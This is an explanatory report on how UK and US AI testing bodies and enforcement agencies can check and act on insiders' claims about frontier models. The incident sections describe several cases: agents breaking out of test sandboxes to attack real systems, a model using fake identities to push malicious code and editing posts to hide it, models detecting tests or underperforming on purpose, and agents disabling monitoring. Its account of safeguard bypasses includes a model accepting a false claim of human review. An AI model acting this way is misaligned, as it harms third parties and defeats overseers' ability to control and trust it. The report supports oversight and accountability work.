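# How AI safety institutes and enforcement agencies handle insiders' claims about AI models

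## The bodies that test AI models, the agencies that enforce the law, and the insiders

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and some of the people who see the results come to believe that a model is more dangerous than the company has told the public. If they warn the government, it can turn to two kinds of office. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up since 2023, can examine the model but cannot punish the company or order it to stop. Enforcement agencies, such as attorneys general and consumer protection authorities, can sue or fine the company but often lack the staff and access to check whether the warning is true.

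In July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of its test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine that an employee had seen the danger beforehand and told a government body. They doubt that US law would clearly have protected that employee. It is equally unclear what the government body could have done with the warning. Staff at the US government's AI testing centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, could have run a similar test and watched whether the model tried to get out, but only if OpenAI gave them the model. If they had confirmed the danger, they could only have told OpenAI and their colleagues in government. The Attorney General of California,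 where OpenAI has its headquarters, could have gone to court, but only if the company was breaking a specific law, and probably only after someone else had run the test.

The employee in this example is an insider, a current or former employee, contractor or adviser of an AI developer who knows things the public does not. An insider claim is an insider's statement that a model, a safeguard or the company's conduct is more dangerous than outsiders have heard. OpenAI is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. The Commerce Department centre is a testing body, a government institute that evaluates AI models but cannot penalise companies or give them orders. Its main tool is the model evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. Evaluations depend on model access, the permission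 and technical means to run tests on a model, sometimes including unreleased versions or versions without safeguards. In Britain and the United States, developers mostly grant this access under voluntary agreements, without being legally required to.

The Attorney General heads an enforcement agency, a public authority that can investigate, sue, fine or give binding orders under a law. Before it acts, the agency needs a legal hook, which is a specific duty it can show the company broke or a specific power it can rely on. If the testing centre wanted the Attorney General to take up the matter, it would make a referral, which formally passes a matter from one public body to another for action. Sharing any company secrets in the file would require a disclosure gateway, a legal provision that lets one public body give confidential information to another. The employee would want the original warning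 to count as a protected disclosure, a report that the law shields from retaliation because of what it contains and who receives it.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded its testing body as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce that had started work that April, according to the OECD's policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). In the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the government gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It was to evaluate advanced systems, carry out safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and the public. The planned evaluations covered four areas: abilities that would help criminals or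 weapon-makers, harms to society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of a system's safeguards, and abilities that could lead to a loss of human control.

Ministers argued that the institute was needed because most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, where governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. The institute was meant to provide an independent check and give its findings to policymakers and regulators, who could then decide what to do. Ministers said it "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

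In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. According to the OECD entry, the change came a month earlier and broadened the mandate, adding cyber threats and hostile uses of AI to the original work on model safety. The institute remained a research directorate inside a ministry. It says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million for research grants, and priority use of British public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before and after companies release them.

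Its place in government has become less clear. Until July 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and it still describes itself as part of the department. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dismantled DSIT almost at once. Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* (2026) examines the decision from the technology industry's perspective. Huxiu's Chinese-language *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), citing a written statement to the House of Lords of 21 July, reports that science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, digital affairs to the culture department, and AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates government.

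The institute has most likely moved to the Cabinet Office along with AI strategy. The best evidence is the Cabinet Office's notice of 23 September, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), since departments normally announce appointments to their own bodies. A formal statement of the institute's new parent would outweigh this inference. The move matters somewhat to insiders in practice, because a ministry's legal powers to receive and pass on information can differ from those of its predecessor.

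### The US centre, CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the American testing body in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, noted that the new name left out the word "safety" and quoted Lutnick's promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre remained part of NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers that month.

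The centre's third name came from a change in federal vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published that day. The order covers official documents and communications across the federal government, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). NIST last edited its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day. By 12 October the press was using the centre's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so the change came within two weeks of the order. The abbreviation also appears in an official notice of 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Documents from before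 October 2026 use the older names, and CAISSI's website still lists an assessment of a Chinese model under the name CAISI.

CAISSI's remit is narrower than the British institute's, and more commercial. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and represents the United States abroad against what NIST regards as burdensome regulation of American technology. The page does not list loss of human control, which British ministers named in 2023 as one of four priorities, or any role in receiving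 complaints from company staff.

Estimates of the US centre's budget differ. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News on 8 November 2026, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, puts it at about $15 million, made up of the $10 million that Congress appropriated and half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spending over two years. By that count the British institute has almost six times the money, and it also has more than three times the staff. The two figures are compatible, and $10 million is the better guide to the centre's budget once the loan runs out.

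Congress has discussed raising the sum. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, but it has not advanced. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would provide $20 million, the most its sponsors could include under a House spending ceiling. It would also establish the centre in statute. The responsibilities listed above currently exist only by administrative decision, so a later administration could withdraw them. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the centre.

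The centre is small but has a strong technical reputation. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. Its leadership has been unstable. The White House removed one director in April 2026 within days of his appointment, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now acting director, and the White House is drawing the centre's senior officials closer to itself.

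The British institute has also recruited from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its new vice-chair, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has led teams in the industry. An employee who brings a claim to either body may well find former colleagues there. They will understand the technical point quickly, and they may know the people the claim is about. This will reassure some insiders but not others.

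### The agencies that can act

Six enforcement agencies matter most for claims about frontier developers:

- The California Attorney General enforces state law in the state where most US frontier developers have their headquarters, including SB 53, a 2025 statute on the safety and transparency of frontier AI.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair and deceptive business practices across most of the US economy.
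- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls and, like CAISSI, belongs to the Commerce Department.
- Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect users from illegal and harmful content.
- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces British data protection law.
- The EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.

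The AI Office has the remit that best fits most insiders' claims, and the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate models as well as fine their makers. The other agencies can act on AI models through laws that mostly address other subjects, such as personal data, harmful online content and false advertising. An employee's claim that a model can help design a pathogen may involve none of these, even though it is very important for public safety.

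### Insiders and what they know

Outsiders also find dangerous behaviour in AI models, and governments sometimes act on what they find. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that suspended access to Fable 5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. According to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials in the administration. Others could check the company's claim because Fable 5 was available to customers, and anyone with an account could try to reproduce the jailbreak.

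Outsiders often cannot check an insider's claim. It may concern a model that the company has not released or never will, an internal test whose results the company has not published, or a safeguard that works less well than the company's public documents imply. Outsiders cannot repeat a test on a model they cannot access, and they cannot notice that a report omits a result unless they know that someone obtained it. A testing body with access before release is better placed, but it sees only the versions that the developer chooses to provide, and the insider may know about others.

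Insiders' knowledge can also be incomplete or outdated. An engineer on one team may have seen an alarming result but not the later work that explained it, and the field moves so fast that a former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months. An insider's claim is therefore best treated as strong evidence that there is something to test, but weaker evidence of what the test will find.

Insiders first raised the problem publicly as a group in June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected that sweeping secrecy terms kept them from speaking openly about the dangers they saw. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little help, as Sayidali and colleagues explain, because those laws protect people who report violations of the law, and the risks that the signatories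 feared were not yet illegal. The same gap limits enforcement, since an agency has no legal basis to act against a dangerous practice that no law forbids.

One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had earned at OpenAI to remain free to criticize the company. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

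The letter asked companies to agree to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up an anonymous channel for concerns, support open criticism, and refrain from retaliating against staff who go public after other routes have failed. The anonymous channel was to lead to the company's board, regulators, and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The letter listed the regulators, which have authority, separately from the organisation with technical knowledge, and did not specify how the two would work together.

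In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not because of her objections. Sayidali and colleagues point out that retaliation is hard to prove in such cases. But a third party with access to a model can check a claim about what the model can do without deciding who is right about the dismissal.

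## What it takes to test an insider's claim

Some insider claims give a testing body nothing to test. Jacob Coxon, who trained new AI models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Coxon was well placed to judge, but did not name a model, a behaviour or a skipped test in the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, responded by putting the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, a forecast that no evaluation can confirm.

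### Four kinds of claim

More specific claims fall into four kinds, which call for different evidence.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can guide someone without scientific training through producing a dangerous virus. | Tests of the model, compared with what people manage without it |
| Safeguard | A simple rewording gets past the filter that should block weapons instructions. | Attacks on the safeguard as users meet it |
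| Tendency | When the model cannot finish a task honestly, it deceives people to finish it. | Many runs in realistic conditions, giving a rate |
| Conduct | The company ran a test, disliked the result and left it out of its public report. | Logs, drafts, messages and witnesses |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the sort of experiment needed to test a capability claim. In a study described in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The comparison group is essential because an insider who has watched a model explain a dangerous procedure may not know how much of it an ordinary search would have turned up.

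Safeguard claims are usually the easiest to check, because the insider can describe how to get around the safeguard and a tester can try it. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) recounts how four AISI staff sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. They also got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so measuring the effort an attacker needs is more informative than confirming that a safeguard can fail. For some kinds of malicious request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in that effort between two models released six months apart. A useful safeguard claim is therefore that the filter fails much sooner, or for more kinds of request, than the company has said.

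When an insider claims that a model tends to behave in a certain way, testers can only estimate how often it does so, and the estimate depends on the conditions they choose. Comparisons between models under the same conditions are more reliable. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that others rely on, more often than the company's earlier models.

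Running a model cannot prove a claim about a company's conduct. Testers could repeat a company's test and get a worse result than the published one, but an honest difference in set-up could explain the gap. To establish that someone skipped, altered or hid a test, an investigator needs records of who ran what and when, and people willing to explain them. The New York Times reports that the British institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their models. An insider could bring copies of documents to the British institute or the US centre, but neither could compel the company to hand over the remaining records.

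Many claims concern both what a model can do and what the company did. An insider might say, for example, that a model can write working attack code and that the company concealed this. Testers can check whether the model can write such code. If they confirm it, an investigator has a much stronger reason to look into the concealment.

### What a testing body needs

Testing capacity has five parts: skilled staff, model access, computing power, secure handling, and the freedom to report an unwelcome result.

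Skilled staff are hard to recruit on government pay. The British institute pays everyone below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to join. Former company staff also bring conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. Collin Burns, whom the White House removed as director of the US centre in April, had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI and had given up Anthropic equity to take the post. White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

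Evaluators normally cap how much computation an AI agent may use on a task. AISI showed in July 2026 that raising the cap changes both the agent's measured capability and how difficult a task it can solve. A tester with too little computing power might therefore wrongly conclude that an insider had exaggerated.

Secure handling protects both the public and the model. AISI withholds details of its high-risk test tasks to prevent misuse, and the American agreements with developers allow testing in classified facilities. Unreleased models are also worth stealing. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Geoffrey Irving, described there as a former chief scientist of AISI, told The Guardian in October that the AI companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. A testing body that takes in such models therefore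 needs better security than the companies that made them.

Access to models depends on voluntary agreements. The US centre announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. Under these agreements the centre tests models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Officials from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through TRAINS, a taskforce on AI and national security. Confidentiality terms may limit further sharing of the results.

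These arrangements suit routine testing better than checking a tip. If a testing body asks for an internal version that outsiders should not know exists, the company will realise somebody has talked. The testers could disguise the request by asking for several versions at once, but the company could still refuse.

### What the two bodies have tested

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that by May 2026 the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. The count shows how active the centre was but little about what it found. In one known case, the centre's work with Anthropic showed that a user could get past the company's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

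The British institute has published more about its testing. Between November 2023 and October 2025 it studied more than 30 frontier systems, using automatically graded question sets, long written tasks, simulated environments for agents, attacks by human experts, and experiments with human users. It normally repeated each task ten times per model. In biology and chemistry, it first had specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience answer its open-ended questions. The biology specialists scored 38% and the chemistry specialists 48%. Models outscored the biology specialists in early 2024. On tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, the success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

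The institute wrote that survey to show trends and avoided comparing particular models or developers. Testing an insider's claim requires a finding about one named model, and the institute publishes those too. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. One of its simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster.

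### The July 2026 incident

A British cyber evaluation in July 2026 shows how such a test works and how it can go wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation meant to compare an existing cyber range (a simulated computer network) with a new one. Staff ran seven models on the two ranges, for 122 runs in all, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In each run, an AI agent had to solve a security problem, such as finding a protected piece of data, without human help. Staff gave the models open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do.

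In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 agents took 17 of them, and a GPT-5.6 Sol agent took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

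About a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs (nine of 43) went out of bounds, against one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Mythos 5 rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until the 28th, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation. They had also misconfigured some tasks, so the agent wrongly inferred that it had to go beyond the intended scope to succeed. The misconfiguration does not fully explain the behaviour, since some agents did the same when they had everything they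 needed.

AISI had some warning, because research it published on 21 July had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In one case, also on a misconfigured and impossible task, a model it was testing ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. AISI now concedes it was too slow to revisit its judgement that open internet access was an acceptable risk.

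Testing a claim about a model's tendencies can mean giving the model a chance to do harm. If an insider had warned in June that Mythos 5 would deceive strangers when it got stuck, the direct way to check would have been to give it a hard task and a way to contact strangers. The institute has since begun adding finer network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. These changes make testing safer, but they may also make the test environment less realistic.

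### Why a test can miss what the insider saw

The model that reaches the testing body may differ from the one the insider used. Developers keep training a model until shortly before release, and in 2025 the institute tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Results also depend on the software around the model. On one software engineering benchmark in late 2024, tools built around the model raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model with minimal tools. An insider may have watched a model work with internal tools and a large computing budget that the testers lack. Testers who reproduce the behaviour largely vindicate the insider, while a failure to reproduce it shows only that this version did not do it with this set-up.

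Models can also recognise tests. In April 2026 the institute reported that it had placed an open-source agent inside a sealed test environment. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The institute has also found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, which weakens negative results when testing claims about capabilities.

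After the July incident, AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, but this did not lower the rate of attack. Newer Claude models attacked less but also remarked more often that they were in a test. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the evaluation explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

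When an insider claims that a model tends to behave a certain way, the insider's logs may be better evidence than any test a government can run. Logs from ordinary work inside the company show what the model did when there were fewer signs that it was being evaluated, but a testing body cannot demand them.

### The dispute over British access

The British institute lost part of its access in September 2026. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, without submitting it to the institute. The company had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. US export restrictions had briefly barred foreign users from the model's predecessor in June. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US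 organisations, and that it was working with the US government to widen access to other partners. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that week, so the gap at first affected only one company. But Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, describes British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

The White House's role became public later that month. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior American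 official said that the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, that the companies were American, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

It is unclear whether the request also caused Anthropic's decision at the start of the month. Butcher treats the White House order as the reason Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1, but the press reported the order only after the launch. Anthropic mentioned coordinating with the government, so some earlier contact is likely.

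The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give the institute early access without trouble from Washington, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Butcher adds that the restored access covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and follows lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

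For roughly six weeks, an Anthropic employee worried about Mythos 5.1 could have taken the warning to some of the world's best evaluators, but they did not have the model. Anthropic broke no British rule by withholding it. This could happen again despite the reversal, because access still depends on the companies' consent and, for American companies, on political attitudes in Washington.

### The publication halt and White House control of the US centre

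In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the US centre to stop publishing reports of its model reviews while the government put a new executive order into effect. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which companies could give the government their models up to 30 days before release. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on anonymously sourced reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some officials thought the order was handing the centre's existing work to a new group. The centre kept its access to models and was expected to go on testing them and sharing the results inside government.

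Governments have good reasons to keep some findings private, since a detailed account of how a model helps with cyberattacks could help an attacker. The British institute also shares much of its research only with selected agencies and companies, but it still publishes regularly. In August Congress began asking why the American reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had still not resumed publishing its research. At least one finding did come out after the June instruction, in a joint assessment with the centre that the British institute published in July. It found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

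The White House then sought closer control of the centre's leadership. In the spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, to help manage the centre. In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

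Supporters of the move argue that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that political staff could alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. They have reason to worry, because Cairncross or his office was involved in the request to keep models from the British, the halt on publication and the new management of the centre. The administration also wants American companies to lead the world in AI, and it has been in open conflict with one of them, Anthropic. Officials might therefore be tempted to bury a finding against a company they favour or exaggerate one against a company they dislike. While the halt lasts, the centre could confirm an insider's warning without the insider, Congress or the public learning of it.

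## What an enforcement agency needs before it can act

Even if a testing body confirms an insider's claim, an enforcement agency cannot act on the result alone. It must show that the company broke a particular law, with evidence that a judge or tribunal will accept.

### The powers to compel, sue, fine and order

An enforcement agency may have four powers: to compel a company to produce documents and its staff to testify, to take the company to court, to fine it, and to order it to change what it does. California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack shows the extent of each.

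Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, announced a formal investigation in September 2026, and on 30 September his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a binding demand for information. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader effort to monitor the AI industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he wants court orders ending the practices he alleges, the surrender of any profits from them, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. He has to persuade a judge to grant these because he cannot fine OpenAI or issue such orders himself.

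The subpoena has worked only in part. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A company can dispute how much a subpoena covers, and the agency must then ask a court to enforce it. Still, the investigation produced information that no testing body could have demanded. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

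Other states acted earlier. In early August fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. A preservation letter takes an agency almost no work, and a company that destroys records after receiving one risks penalties in court. The letter may be the most useful thing an agency can do quickly for an insider who fears that logs will disappear.

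British regulators depend less on the courts than the FTC does. Ofcom and the ICO, the data protection authority, can themselves fine a company and issue binding notices, which the company can then appeal. The FTC can demand documents, issue orders after its own hearings, and sue, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the basic federal ban on deceptive practices.

### Why a dangerous model may break no law

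Criminal law punishes people who make biological weapons or break into computers, but it does not generally punish a company because its model could help them. Export controls can restrict who receives a model, as they did with Fable 5 in June 2026, but they do not make a dangerous capability an offence.

In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to generate fake reviews, and the company accepted an order. In December 2025, under new leadership, the commission set the order aside, reasoning that the tool's potential for misuse did not establish that Rytr had broken the law. An insider who reports only that a model could do harm would face the same objection.

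### California's Senate Bill 53

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, gives California a legal basis for enforcement written specifically for frontier developers. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) requires these large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

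This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. The British institute's virus study came close to testing whether this exclusion applies, because its comparison group used only the internet.

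Under SB 53, a company can honestly disclose such a risk and still release the model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But if a company's framework is vague, the Attorney General has little to enforce. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

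Under California's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), large developers face penalties for making a forbidden false statement or for failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or follow their own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

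A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four types of incident require death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

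Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet this threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further, saying the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading is open to dispute, because the exclusion concerns tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. But nobody had died or been injured, and the state would have needed to show that the escape materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

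In October, OpenAI disclosed a case that may be a better candidate. Boone reports that agents the company used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. To treat this as a reportable incident, the state would have to establish that the agents used deception and that catastrophic risk rose materially. Those are technical judgements, and SB 53 does not give the Attorney General or the emergency office the right to run the model to check.

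In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bonta and a state senator have since introduced a bill meant to slow AI development and manage its risks better.

### Turning a technical claim into a legal one

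Suppose an insider at a large developer says its model can help build a weapon, and government testers confirm it. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no grounds to penalise the company if it truthfully disclosed this in its published report and applied the safeguards its framework promises.

Now suppose the insider says that the company published a safety result it knew to be false. The company reported that the model gives novices no meaningful help with a weapon, but the insider has seen an internal trial in which novices with the model did far better than novices without it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so this claim has a legal basis. The Attorney General would have to prove that the company made the statement, that it was false or misleading, and that the error was important enough to matter. The law excuses statements that were made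 in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The state therefore does not have to prove that the company lied, but proof that the company knew the truth would defeat the excuse.

The second claim also requires less work from the testers. Proving the first means establishing what the model can do, while for the second a court can start by comparing the internal result with the published one. The company will probably answer that the internal trial was flawed and that leaving it out was reasonable. Experts would then have to judge the quality of one past experiment, which is easier than testing the model again, provided that the records survive. SB 53 helps a little, because a developer that redacts a required document must keep the unredacted information for five years.

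A claim about a model's capabilities can also become a legal claim if the company's own framework promises certain protections once a model crosses a threshold. If a test shows that the model has crossed it and those protections are missing, their absence is a violation. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI rejected the accusation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

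Older consumer laws offer a similar route. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's ban on unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. The complaint contrasts OpenAI's assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments with agents that were loose for days before Hugging Face alerted the company. The state drew this comparison from OpenAI's own admissions, so it needed no new measurements of the models.

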